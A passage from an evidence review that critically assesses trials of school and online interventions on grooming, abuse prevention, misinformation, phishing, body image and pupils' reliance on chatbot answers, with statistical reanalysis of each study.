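| Gap | 0.29 | 1.63 | 1.75 | 0.65 |

Much of the gap straight after the lesson arose because the control group's scores fell. Their lesson, on coping with aggression, shouldn't have made them forget facts about grooming, so some were probably tired of the questions and answered carelessly. At six months, the pupils taught about grooming scored only 0.15 points higher than they had before the lesson.

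Before the lessons, pupils who scored higher on the knowledge test reported slightly more solicitation and sexualised interaction, with a correlation of 0.16 for each. Older pupils and girls knew more and also reported more of both, which probably explains the pattern. An evaluator therefore can't use a knowledge test to identify which pupils are in danger.

### Exercises that hardly mention groomers

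Some of the same researchers have tested one-hour exercises that teach little about grooming. These are based on the idea that teenagers resist adults who tell them how to behave. In a self-affirmation exercise, pupils choose the values that matter most to them and explain why, which is supposed to make them feel secure enough to accept a warning. They then read research and stories about people's ability to change, and write advice for future pupils.

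*Effects of a Brief Preventive Intervention in Cyberbullying and Grooming in Adolescents* (Calvete, Cortazar and colleagues, 2021) reports two pilot trials of the combination, each at three private schools. The exercise touched on the danger, as its stories included one about solicitation and one about sexting. The control pupils did arithmetic and riddles. *A Growth Mindset and Self-Affirmation Intervention* (Calvete, Fernández-González and Orue, 2023) reports a larger trial in which the control group did an exercise on handling stress.

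| | First pilot | Second pilot | 2023 trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 339, in three groups | 214 | 1,085 |
| Last survey | One month | One month | Six months |
| Sexualised interaction overall | No clear effect | No clear effect | Rose less than in the control group, but only among pupils without earlier victimisation |
| Link with solicitation, exercise v control | 0.26 v 0.50 | −0.24 v 0.09 | Not the main comparison |

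Like the grooming lesson, the pilots produced a weaker link without a clear reduction in interaction. The second pilot shows why a weaker link alone is poor evidence of protection. The link was significantly weaker among pupils who did the exercise, but their average interaction rose from 0.20 to 0.30. The other pupils' average stayed at 0.29, so the two groups ended almost level. The second pilot did find less cyberbullying by pupils who had done the exercise.

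In the 2023 trial, pupils who had not previously been victimised online showed smaller increases in sexualised interaction, sexting and aggression towards other pupils after the self-affirmation exercise than after the stress exercise. Pupils who had already been victimised did better with the stress exercise. Giving everyone the self-affirmation exercise might therefore help the first group but leave the second with the less suitable exercise. Grooming appears to have been a planned target this time, because *Wise Interventions in the Digital Society*, a University of Deusto trial registration with the same grant number, lists it as one of its conditions.

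These findings make the 2022 result harder to interpret, because the control lesson in that trial also contained a self-affirmation exercise and the message that people can change. If such exercises protect pupils, as the pilots suggest, the trial underestimated the grooming lesson's effect. But if they harm pupils who have been victimised before, part of the difference between the groups could come from harm done by the control lesson. A third group with a neutral lesson would have helped to separate these possibilities.

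### One session in a longer course

Safety.Net, another Spanish programme, has 16 one-hour sessions on problems that include cyberbullying, grooming and gambling. One session covers grooming, and earlier sessions on false profiles and privacy are also relevant to it. Ortega-Barón, González-Cabrera and colleagues (2021) tested the course on 120 pupils aged 11 to 14 and compared them with 45 who did not take it. They did not assign pupils at random.

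The average grooming score fell from 0.29 to 0.25 in the taught group and rose from 0.04 to 0.51 in the control group. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, though small by the researchers' own standard. But the control group reported almost no grooming at the start, so its score had little room to fall. Its rise also amounts to only about 21 points across 45 pupils, and since one pupil can score up to 30 on the questionnaire, a handful of pupils could account for all of it.

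The score combines solicitation with pupils' responses, so we can't tell whether adults solicited pupils less or pupils responded less. Schools closed for the pandemic before the last module, and pupils answered the final survey at home during lockdown, when some may have had a parent in the room. Many pupils dropped out. Ortega-Barón and colleagues reasonably call the study exploratory. It justifies running a randomised trial, but we can infer very little from it about what the trial would find.

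### Sixty schools in Brazil

The Spanish researchers controlled what pupils saw on their screens or, for Safety.Net, gave teachers 30 hours of training. A government trying to reach every school has less control. In *Growing up without violence (GWV)*, Kiss, Leal and colleagues (2026) tested a Brazilian programme under more ordinary conditions. The programme covers sexual abuse within families, sexual exploitation and how to report either. The researchers randomly assigned 60 public schools near Recife, half to the programme and half to a waiting list. Each programme school chose two teachers for training and then decided what to teach and how often.

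About four months after the first survey, pupils aged 12 to 17 knew no more in the programme schools than in the others:

- On recognising abuse, including grooming, they averaged 7.33 out of 12, compared with 7.21 in the control schools. After adjustment the difference was 0.02, with a 95% range of −0.19 to 0.23.
- On the risks of sexual activity online, they averaged 11.50 out of 15, compared with 11.51.
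- If someone leaked a nude image of them or harassed them sexually online, 79.9% said they would seek help, compared with 81.7%.

The final survey included more than 2,000 pupils, so these estimates are precise enough to rule out anything more than a small average gain in knowledge.

Many pupils probably never had the lessons. In the programme schools, 26.5% remembered ever having a class or activity on preventing unwanted touching, almost the same as the 27.1% in the control schools. Pupils might not have counted a class that dealt only with online risks, but a programme about sexual abuse should still have raised the figure. Negotiations with the authorities had cut the time for teaching from eight months to three. Three of the 30 schools sent nobody to the training, and two teachers can't easily reach nearly 300 eligible pupils in a school.

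The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the lessons affect pupils who receive them, but better evidence of what a government can expect if it trains two teachers per school and leaves the rest to them. Pupils did no better in schools whose teachers reported using more of the material, which is slight evidence that delivery doesn't fully explain the results. But that comparison covers few schools and relies on teachers' own reports.

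Between the two surveys, the share of pupils who said they would seek help rose from about 70% to 80% in the programme schools. It rose by about as much in the control schools, which were still waiting for the programme, so the increase is not evidence that the programme worked.

Kiss and colleagues asked pupils about abuse but did not use it as an outcome. In the first survey, 5.7% said someone had forced them to have sex, and 5.6% said they had had sex in exchange for money, gifts or favours. Four months would also have been a short time to see abuse fall.

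### Twenty-four trials without a measure of abuse

Schools taught children about sexual abuse long before most children had phones. Cochrane's *School-based programmes for the prevention of child sexual abuse*, a 2015 systematic review, covers 24 trials with 5,802 children in seven countries. The programmes ranged from one 45-minute session to eight 20-minute sessions. They typically taught children safety rules, how to distinguish different kinds of touching and different kinds of secrets, and whom to tell about abuse.

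| Outcome | Evidence | Result (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, tested by questionnaire | 18 trials, 4,657 children | Effect size 0.61 (0.45 to 0.78) |
| Knowledge, applied to short invented situations | 11 trials, 1,688 children | Effect size 0.45 (0.24 to 0.65) |
| Protective behaviour | 2 trials, 102 children | Odds ratio 5.71 (1.98 to 16.51) |
| Disclosing past or current abuse | 3 trials, 1,788 children | Odds ratio 3.56 (1.13 to 11.24) |
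| Anxiety or fear | 3 trials, 795 children | Effect size −0.08 (−0.22 to 0.07) |
| Abuse itself | No adequate measurement | Unknown |

The knowledge gains are solid and lasted for up to six months in the few trials that checked. The effect on protective behaviour appears very large, but the estimate is based on 102 children, fewer than one in 50 of those in the review, and ranges from a doubling of the odds to a sixteenfold increase.

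Disclosure may be the most valuable outcome in the table, because telling someone may end the abuse. Unlike most figures in a harm survey, a higher number is better here, provided the disclosures are of abuse that had already happened. But the evidence is uncertain, because when the reviewers allowed for children being in the same classes or schools, the odds ratio fell to about 3 and the range widened to include no effect.

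Children who had the lessons became no more anxious on average, which should reassure schools that hesitate to raise the subject. No trial measured whether parents became more anxious.

It is unclear how far this applies to online grooming. A rule about touching does not help a 13-year-old whose new friend has so far offered only sympathy and compliments. Advice about secrets and whom to tell is more useful, because groomers often want to keep both the friendship and its sexual side secret. WHO notes that acquaintances and other young people commit most online violence against children, including many kinds of sexual exploitation, yet some programmes warn almost exclusively about unknown adults. The Spanish surveys also asked only about adults, so they would have missed a 16-year-old boyfriend who demanded pictures.

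### Evidence from moderators

All the grooming trials above rely on what pupils report. Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025), in *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, used moderators' records instead. They tested warning messages, not lessons, on Pigg Party, a Japanese avatar chat app used mostly by teenagers. Takano works for CyberAgent, which runs the app.

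Software looked for players whose pattern of contacts suggested they might soon break the app's rules against grooming or be targeted by someone who did. Each day it picked up to 200 such players from a randomly chosen half of all users and sent them a message. The message said that how they played could lead to trouble, and reminded them not to share contact details, agree to meet or send pictures of themselves. Players at equal risk in the other half received no message.

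Among players with female avatars, the rate of grooming-related violations was 22% lower than in the control group in the first two weeks and 14% lower in weeks nine to twelve. They were also the targets of 11% fewer violations in avatar chats in the first month and 8% fewer in weeks nine to twelve. In direct messages, the improvement was clear only for the first two weeks. The warnings had no clear effect on players with male avatars.

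Moderators' records aren't skewed by pupils who have learned to give the answers a careful person would give, but they have gaps. A groomer who moves the conversation to another app is not counted. A child who sends a groomer a photograph counts as a violator, so the records do not separate offenders from victims. The average avatar age of the high-risk players was over 23, so many of them were probably adults.

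Even so, a short message changed recorded behaviour for about three months, while the Spanish lesson's effect on behaviour is uncertain. Timing may partly explain the difference, since the message reached players while they were using the app in a risky way, whereas a lesson may come months before a pupil needs it. No trial has compared the two, or tested whether a warning works better on pupils who have already had the lesson.

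## Media literacy: false news, phishing and body image

While lessons on grooming prepare pupils for one kind of approach, media-literacy lessons aim to help them judge any message or image they come across, such as a health rumour, an email that seems to come from a bank or a friend's edited photograph. Three trials tested lessons on these subjects.

| | Bihar, India | Netherlands | Victoria, Australia |
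|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Health rumours | Phishing | Appearance on social media |
| Ages | 13 to 18 | 8 to 13 | 11 to 15 |
| Pupils | 13,592 | 353 | 892 |
| Lessons | Four of 90 minutes | One of 40 minutes | Four of 50 minutes |
| Comparison group | English lessons | Test only | Usual health lessons |
| Last measurement | About four months after the lessons | 16 weeks after the lesson | 12 months after the first survey |

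The Indian and Dutch pupils were tested on whether they could tell true from false. The Australian researchers measured whether pupils felt better about their bodies, and body image was much harder to change.

### Suspicion and skill

Discernment is the ability to believe true claims and reject false ones. A lesson that makes pupils distrust everything can lead them to reject more false claims without improving their discernment.

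| | True claims believed | False claims believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| After a lesson that improves discernment | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| After a lesson that spreads distrust | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Both lessons halve belief in false claims, so both would score equally well on a test containing only false claims. But the second lesson has only made pupils more suspicious. The same thing happened with AI when students rejected its correct answers after a lesson.

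Distrust also causes more mistakes in daily life than on a test, because most tests contain as many false items as true ones, while most people meet more true claims than false ones. If 90 of every 100 claims a pupil meets are true, the pupil in the example makes 24 mistakes before any lesson, doubting 18 true claims and believing six false ones. The total falls to 21 after the lesson in discernment but doubles to 48 after the lesson in distrust. Believing one fake bank email could be worse than ignoring several real ones, but an evaluator still has to count both kinds of mistake to know whether a lesson was worthwhile.

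### Six hours of lessons in Bihar

*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a cluster randomised trial in 583 villages in Bihar, India's poorest state. Health rumours are common there, and 55% of pupils in the control group believed that exorcism could cure snake bites.

The researchers worked with Jeevika, a state agency for rural livelihoods, which found families whose children wanted to take a free certificate course. The researchers then randomly chose which villages would get a course about misinformation. Pupils in the other villages had four lessons in conversational English, an active control with the same amount of teaching and similar group exercises. Pupils signed up before they knew which course they would get.

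The misinformation course ran after school in village libraries for about 14 weeks. The first lesson explained what misinformation is and the damage it can do. The second covered biases, such as the tendency to accept whatever confirms an existing belief. In the third, pupils learned to check sources and decide what was worth passing on. The last was about vaccines and how to disagree with relatives, which is difficult in families where children are expected not to contradict their elders. One pupil played a parent repeating a rumour at dinner and another played the child. Pupils also had homework, including family discussions, and took home summary sheets.

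A few weeks after the course, 12,008 pupils rated eight health claims, half of them true. Only two of the eight had come up in class. Taught pupils were better at telling true claims from false ones by 0.32 standard deviations, which puts the average taught pupil above about 63% of the control group. The course reduced belief in all four false claims, from 0.18 standard deviations for the claim that mobile-phone towers cause cancer to 0.44 for the claim that cow urine cures COVID-19. Taught pupils also made better choices about which claims they would share, by 0.21 standard deviations.

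These results include pupils who skipped lessons. The average pupil in the trial attended three of the four lessons, and only about half attended all four.

### Did they just become more suspicious?

Pupils who took the course also believed the true claims slightly less. Amar and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off in a country where established news outlets often broadcast falsehoods. During the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, for example, some showed video-game footage as real combat. That is a fair reason to doubt the news, but the true claims in the survey included the value of handwashing, seat belts and COVID-19 vaccines, which pupils gain nothing by doubting. The drop was no longer detectable four months after the course, when the researchers telephoned a random sample of 2,059 pupils and one parent or guardian of each.

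| Four months later | Discernment | Rejecting false claims | Believing true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, health | 0.26 (0.17 to 0.35) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.02) |
| Pupils, politics | 0.31 (0.21 to 0.41) | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.39) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.07) |
| Parents, health | 0.27 (0.16 to 0.38) | 0.28 (0.18 to 0.38) | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08) |

*Effects in standard deviations. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.*

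A lesson that only made pupils warier could still appear to teach discernment, because it could lower belief in the false claims while barely changing belief in the true ones. Nearly every pupil believed the true health claims. A vague warning to be careful will not sway someone who is certain that smoking causes lung cancer, but it may sway someone who is half-convinced about exorcism.

The political results make this less likely. The course avoided politics because the state government was a partner, and the political claims went viral during the 2024 election, after the lessons had ended. Pupils were probably less sure of the true political claims than they were about smoking, so suspicion could have lowered their belief more. Yet belief in true political claims hardly changed, while belief in false ones fell by 0.31. These results are also the best evidence that pupils had learned a method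 and not just a list of myths.

Pupils may have remained somewhat distrustful in general, though more of sources than of claims. At the follow-up, they trusted unreliable sources less, by 0.14, but did not trust reliable ones more (the estimate was −0.07, with a range from −0.15 to 0.01).

On theory questions about cognitive and media biases, which the second lesson had covered, the Bihar pupils did no better than pupils who had studied English (p = 0.64). Be Internet Awesome had the opposite result, teaching vocabulary without clearly changing habits. An evaluator who had tested only the Bihar pupils' vocabulary would have concluded that the course had failed.

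The misinformation course may have less effect elsewhere because of who taught it. A media-literacy organisation chose its 50 teachers from 400 applicants, including journalists, professors and fact-checkers, while a local consultant recruited the English teachers separately. Better teaching alone can't explain the result, because an English course, however well taught, would not have taught pupils about cow urine. But ordinary schools would have to run the misinformation course with their existing teachers. Amar and colleagues put the cost at $4.84 per pupil, or less than $1 with existing teachers and without the start-up costs, but the trial did not test the cheaper version.

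### From the survey to the dinner table

Rating claims for a researcher is different from judging a claim heard from a relative. The sharing result measures what pupils intended to do, not what they did. For many the question was hypothetical, because only 11.5% owned a phone and 19% used the internet, and most would pass on a rumour by word of mouth.

Amar and colleagues tried to measure behaviour with two offers. Pupils entered a lottery and chose whether their prize would be a subscription to a serious newspaper or to an entertainment magazine. They could also volunteer as "truth ambassadors", who would help local government dispel rumours in a crisis. The course had no clear effect on these choices. Most pupils in both groups gave the most public-spirited answers available, which left little room for improvement, and preferring a newspaper is an indirect measure of whether someone spreads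 rumours.

The article attributes a change in these behaviours to boys and suggests that conservative norms held girls back from public roles. That may be true of the attitudes pupils expressed, which clearly differed between boys and girls, but the difference in the two behavioural offers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

Pupils who took the course reported checking facts more often in the past two months and said they would be less likely to share a friend's misinformation. They were no more willing to correct the friend. The researchers wanted to find out whether more pupils got vaccinated, a much closer measure of harm, but could not get the records.

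The result for parents is the closest the trial comes to evidence from daily life. Parents had no lessons, so any real improvement in how they judged health claims must have come from conversation at home or from the summary sheets. But the effect on parents was about as large as the effect on pupils, which is surprising for second-hand teaching. Some pupils may have overheard the telephone interview and helped with the answers. The researchers could not robustly detect an effect on parents' answers to anything except the health claims. Even so, no other school trial described so far found a benefit for people outside the school.

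### Large averages and smaller trials

Averages across many experiments look even better than the Bihar results. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024), a meta-analysis of 49 experiments with 81,155 participants, including college students and adults recruited online, gives these effect sizes:

- 0.27 for believing less misinformation
- 0.76 for discernment
- 1.04 for sharing less misinformation

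The last figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that the average person who had a lesson shared less misinformation than 85% of those who had none. It also reverses the usual order on the outcome ladder. Different experiments measured different outcomes, so the average for sharing may come from a few small studies with very large effects. The corresponding effect in Bihar was 0.21, from about 12,000 pupils. For discernment, Amar and colleagues cite effects of 0.11 from a set of written tips in India and 0.12 to 0.15 from a four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire. The Indian tips helped urban internet users, who read them online, but had no effect on people who received them face to face. A school would be wiser to plan for 0.3 at most than for 0.76.

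Rodríguez Castillo, Mendoza Carrera and colleagues (2026) conducted the most recent meta-analysis, *Media Literacy Education and Misinformation in Social Media Among Adolescents*. They reviewed 46 studies published between 2019 and 2025 and combined the results of 18. They concluded that lessons make adolescents significantly better at identifying misinformation and less inclined to share it. Lessons on checking sources were particularly effective, as was "inoculation", which prepares people for manipulation by showing them weakened examples of it.

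This broadly supports the Bihar result but adds little about daily life, because the sharing results again cover only intentions. Unless pupils also judged true items, their better identification of misinformation could reflect general distrust. The review's methods are another reason for caution. A peer reviewer complained that the first version omitted the exact search terms and gave inconsistent dates, but approved the revision. Rodríguez Castillo and colleagues also graded study quality partly with AMSTAR 2, a checklist meant for reviews. Some of the 46 studies may therefore have been reviews themselves, in which case the same evidence could have been counted twice.

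The 2024 meta-analysis found stronger effects for programmes with several sessions than for those with one. In Bihar, Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* tested a one-hour training in an experiment with 1,224 people around the 2019 election. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) notes that this training had no effect and contrasts it with the months-long course. But the one-hour training dealt with an election, when people have political reasons to believe what suits them, so length was not the only difference.

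Attendance in the later trial also suggests that the amount of teaching matters. Pupils showed no effect unless they attended at least two lessons, and most outcomes required three. Amar and colleagues warn against relying on this, since pupils who kept coming were probably keener to begin with. A follow-on study in Brazilian public schools will compare two ways of teaching media literacy, according to Schoenberger, who wrote about the Bihar trial. It may help separate the effect of the teaching method from the effect of the amount of teaching.

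### Forty minutes on phishing

In *How Effective is Anti-Phishing Training for Children?*, Lastdrager, Carvajal Gallardo and colleagues (2017) tested a much shorter lesson at Dutch primary schools. The study involved 353 pupils at six schools, according to the University of Twente's *Anti-phishing training for children works, but not for long*. In nearly every class, someone knew of a relative who had fallen for a phishing message.

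The lesson was a 40-minute presentation that used stories about children. Pupils learned to check the sender's address in an email, the real destination of a link, the spelling and style, and any threats or false urgency. Before entering information on a website, they learned to check its address and whether the connection was secure. They then took a test in which they judged six emails and four websites, half of them genuine, and afterwards discussed the right answers. The control group took the test without the lesson or the discussion.

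Pupils were suspicious of messages before training. Burghard's *Children's Understanding and Experiences with Online Phishing Threats*, a review of seven studies, gives average scores of 3.74 out of 5 for recognising fakes and 2.26 out of 5 for recognising genuine messages. The combined score of six out of ten matches the university's figure for children without training. On these scores, pupils called 75% of the fakes fake, but they also called 55% of the genuine messages fake, more than the 50% expected from guessing.

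Older pupils are not much better at spotting phishing. Burghard describes a test in which 83 teenagers in north-east England correctly identified 70% of phishing emails and 50% of genuine ones. Taking a phishing test may have made both age groups more suspicious than usual.

The Dutch lesson raised the total score by 14%. That is just under one more correct answer per pupil if it means 14% of the original score, or about one and a half more if it means 14 percentage points. Most of the gain came from identifying fake messages. The score for genuine messages did not change, so pupils got better at telling the two apart without becoming more distrustful.

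Four weeks after the lesson, pupils had lost their gain in spotting fake emails and caught no more of them than the control group. Over the same weeks, however, they became better at recognising genuine emails, and by the fourth week they wrongly rejected significantly fewer of them than untaught pupils did. The lesson had therefore still improved their discernment, though no longer in a way that protects them from fraud. It is best known as a lesson that pupils forgot. The University of Twente's *UT researcher to receive PhD for research into phishing* states that after four weeks children were getting the same scores as before the lesson, which is not quite accurate because it omits the improvement on genuine emails.

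Lastdrager and colleagues did not set out to find this pattern, which has at least two possible explanations. Pupils may have remembered how to check an address but lost the alarm that made them apply the check strictly. People who are less alarmed accept more messages of both kinds, so they score lower on fakes and higher on genuine messages. The discussion after the first test may also have helped, because pupils learned then that some messages they had rejected were real. The control group had no such discussion, and any benefit from it could appear only in the later tests.

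Grinwis (2026), in *Phishing training for Children*, found that a presentation at a Dutch secondary school made pupils better at telling malicious web addresses from harmless ones. This suggests that older pupils can learn the skill too, but the Dutch primary-school results show why how well pupils do weeks later matters more than how well they do right after the training.

### A link on WhatsApp

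Pupils who know how to spot phishing do not always use that knowledge, even during a test. In an Austrian study of pupils aged 12 to 17 that Burghard reviews, 89% said they would hover over a link to see where it went before clicking, but few did so when given actual emails. Almost all knew that opening unwanted attachments was unsafe, yet only 19% considered an unwanted attachment suspicious when they saw one. They judged emails mainly by appearance and trusted any that looked professional. This excessive trust is probably more dangerous than the Dutch pupils' excessive suspicion.

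A Saudi researcher set the kind of trap the ThinkUKnow evaluators had proposed, sending links over WhatsApp to 30 primary pupils. One group's link led to a page explaining that they had just fallen for a phishing attack and how to avoid the next one, while the control group received a harmless link. Seven of the 30 children opened the first link. In a second round, when both groups received fake links, three did.

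The experiment showed no significant difference between the groups. Children in the control group may have grown wary of odd links, or their parents may have talked to them. The experiment was also far too small to be conclusive. Only pupils who opened the link saw the lesson, so it taught seven children at most. The experiment is more useful as a model for measuring behaviour, because the children did not know that anyone was testing them when the first message arrived.

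### Edited pictures still hurt

Gordon, Jarman and colleagues (2021), in *Outcomes of a Cluster Randomized Controlled Trial of the SoMe Social Media*, tested SoMe, a programme of four weekly lessons in which pupils examine advertisements, celebrities' posts and their friends' pages, and discuss how realistic they are. Pupils also practise responding to unkind comments and presenting themselves online with less emphasis on looks. The developers hoped that pupils who learned to recognise idealised images would compare themselves less with those images, and so be less unhappy with their bodies and less inclined to diet.

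The researchers worked with eight schools in Victoria, Australia. According to the methods section, they randomly assigned whole year groups within each school to SoMe or to their usual health lessons, though the abstract describes assigning whole schools. Trained visitors taught the lessons, and pupils answered surveys before the programme, a week after it, and six and twelve months after the first survey.

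Across all pupils, SoMe did not improve body satisfaction, dieting, self-esteem or depressive symptoms at any point. The only clear difference favoured the comparison group. Pupils' efforts to build muscle declined over the year in both groups, but by 0.19 standard deviations less among those who had taken SoMe. The results by sex were more mixed.

| | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Girls: dieting | 0.24 lower | No clear difference |
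| Girls: depressive symptoms | 0.22 lower | No clear difference |
| Boys: self-esteem | 0.29 higher | No clear difference |
| Boys: dieting | No clear difference | 0.23 higher |
| Boys: efforts to build muscle | No clear difference | 0.29 higher |
| Either sex: dissatisfaction with their bodies | No clear difference | No clear difference |

*Differences are in standard deviations, compared with the change in the control group.*

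The benefits for girls would be valuable if they were real, because dieting is one of the best-established risk factors for eating disorders. But Gordon and colleagues made 27 comparisons among the girls (nine outcomes at three times), and one or two would look significant by chance alone. The dieting result (p = 0.005) is stronger than the one for depressive symptoms (p = 0.038), but neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Both effects had faded by twelve months.

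The same caution applies to the apparent harm to boys. The survey's questions about muscle included one on how often pupils thought about changing their exercise, which can be healthy. Gordon and colleagues considered whether seeing pictures of muscular bodies in class had led boys to compare themselves, but doubted that this had much effect because boys see such pictures constantly. Still, this evidence does not justify recommending the programme for boys.

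Two earlier, smaller studies had more encouraging results. In one, a single session called Digital Bodies improved British adolescents' satisfaction with their bodies for eight weeks. The longer follow-up in SoMe does not explain the difference, because its pupils were not clearly happier with their bodies even a week after the last lesson.

The lessons may not have taught pupils what they were meant to. Gordon and colleagues suggest that 12- and 13-year-olds may have found it hard to apply critical thinking outside class, or that visiting teachers were less persuasive than familiar ones. The surveys did not measure whether pupils got better at recognising edited or selective pictures, so the trial cannot show whether they failed to learn this or learned it but did not benefit.

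There is some reason to suspect the second. Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment in which adolescent girls could tell that images had been edited and still rated them as highly attractive. A pupil who stops believing a rumour about cow urine will no longer be influenced by it, but a pupil may know that nobody looks like an edited picture and still want to look like that.

The pressure also comes from peers, whose opinions are real even if their photographs are edited. A lesson that changes one pupil's mind about a picture does not change what classmates admire. Adolescents seek comments on their appearance from friends, and a girl who learns that everyone edits their pictures has a reason to edit her own. *Adolescents' Lived Experiences of Social Media on Perceived Body Image*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that boys face a lean, muscular ideal and that both sexes became more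 critical of themselves.

The SoMe lessons also took only 200 minutes in total, while adolescents report spending about three hours a day on social media. Gordon and colleagues suggest refresher sessions, more attention to what pupils think their friends expect, and prompts that appear while pupils are using social media.

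## AI lessons tested in Estonia and France

Lessons about chatbots may succeed more easily than lessons about body image, because someone who spots a chatbot's mistake has no reason to go on believing it. The lessons are also easier to test, because researchers can show pupils wrong answers and count how many they accept. Two studies, one in Estonia and one in France, compared how taught and untaught secondary-school pupils responded when a chatbot gave them poor answers.

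### Three more minutes of reading

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 36 Estonian pupils in their final year of school. Every pupil read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The taught group also read about how it predicts the next piece of text, its limitations and risks, and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. They read for 4.3 minutes on average and the control group for 0.9, so the extra material took about three and a half minutes.

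The pupils then tried eight logic and maths puzzles from a competition for 7th- and 8th-graders. With each puzzle, they saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution and decided whether to use it. If they turned it down, they picked from four other answers. Four of ChatGPT's solutions were wrong. In one of these, it calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer.

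| | Taught (19 pupils) | Control (17 pupils) | Difference in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) | 48.7% | 55.9% | −7.2 (−27 to 13) |
| Under-reliance (rejecting right answers) | 36.8% | 19.1% | 17.7 (2 to 33) |

*The ranges are calculated from the published standard deviations.*

The paper's title states that the lesson does not reduce over-reliance, but the trial was too small to show that. The range includes both a fall of 27 points, which would cut over-reliance by almost half, and a rise of 13 points. The reported p value of 0.236 also overstates the evidence for a benefit. It matches a one-tailed test, and the usual two-tailed test gives about 0.47, though neither value is close to significant.

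The rise in under-reliance is also tentative, although it is statistically significant (p = 0.025, two-tailed). Puppart and Aru compared the groups on seven outcomes, including confidence and decision time, and a Bonferroni correction for seven would require a p value below about 0.007. They also excluded five pupils for reading the intervention text in less than 30 seconds, but describe no such rule for the control text. Excluding the most careless readers from only one group would probably make the lesson look more effective than it was.

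Seeing ChatGPT's mistakes may have made pupils distrust it in general, which would explain why a text about its limits led them to reject its correct answers. Puppart and Aru doubted this because general distrust should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance may have fallen by as much as under-reliance rose, since a fall of 17.7 points is well within the range for that estimate. Some media-literacy lessons have also caused general distrust, which makes this explanation more plausible.

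Pupils' decision times fit this explanation. Pupils who took longer over the wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), which Puppart and Aru link to slow, analytical thinking. But pupils who took longer over the right answers also rejected more of them (0.35). If slow thinking had mainly helped pupils find errors, those who took longer over the right answers should have accepted more of them.

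Many pupils may have been unable to check the solutions, and a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes is of limited use to someone who can't tell which answers are wrong. When pupils rejected a wrong answer, they chose the right one only 22 times out of 69 (32%), and guessing among the four options would have given 25%. On two of the puzzles, they chose the right answer 3 times out of 35.

### How often must the AI be wrong?

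Taught pupils accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, so whether they made fewer mistakes overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the trial, ChatGPT was wrong half the time. Averaging the two error rates shows that taught pupils wrongly accepted or rejected its answer 42.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the control group.

For other error rates, let *w* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong. The text prevents 7.2 errors for every 100 wrong AI answers and causes 17.7 for every 100 right ones. The errors prevented equal the errors caused when 7.2 × *w* = 17.7 × (1 − *w*), or when *w* is about 0.71. Taught pupils would therefore make fewer errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 71% of the time.

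| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Errors per 100 answers, taught | Errors per 100 answers, control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.0 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 42.8 | 37.5 |
| 71% | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| 90% | 47.5 | 52.2 |

Few pupils would keep using a chatbot that was wrong 71% of the time. The 71% threshold is a worked example rather than a finding, because it treats the trial's point estimates as exact. If the text reduced over-reliance by 27 points, the most favourable figure in the range, the threshold would drop to about 39%. If it left over-reliance unchanged or increased it, taught pupils would do worse at any error rate. The calculation also assumes that pupils would accept the same shares of right and wrong answers however reliable the AI was, but people who rarely see it fail may well become less careful.

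Another assumption is that both errors are equally harmful. With an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, the text would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 22 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true of medical advice, but it is unlikely to be true of ordinary homework.

The trial also made under-reliance more harmful than it usually is. When pupils rejected a solution, the researchers removed it from the options, so pupils who rejected the right answer were certain to get the puzzle wrong. Outside the trial, a pupil who ignores a correct answer can still work it out alone, and may learn more by doing so.

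### A two-hour workshop in France

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson that included practice, in a study of 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at one French school. The taught group attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. The class discussed common problems in chatbots' answers. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt (the instruction typed into a chatbot), predicted whether it would work, tried it, judged the result and improved the prompt if necessary.

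Two days later, these pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot's help. Pupils who had not taken the workshop had the same session. Each problem came on paper with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils this. For each problem, pupils chose whether to use the suggested prompt, judged the chatbot's response, asked a follow-up question if they wanted to, and wrote an answer in their own words.

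| | Taught (76 pupils) | Untaught (40 pupils) | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% | 0.022 |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% | 0.385 |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% | Below 0.001 |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 0.040 |

These results show pupils' actual behaviour, though only in a classroom exercise, not their predictions of it. The increase in follow-up questions is the most impressive, with an effect size of 0.80.

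As in Estonia, it matters whether taught pupils became better at telling good prompts from vague ones or just rejected more of both. They rejected more of the vague prompts without clearly rejecting more of the good ones. But chance could explain why the gap between the groups was wider for vague prompts (p = 0.228), and taught pupils were not significantly better overall at telling the two kinds apart (p = 0.150). More encouragingly, taught pupils were better at recognising whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their judgements of those answers depended more on whether the prompt had been complete (p = 0.012).

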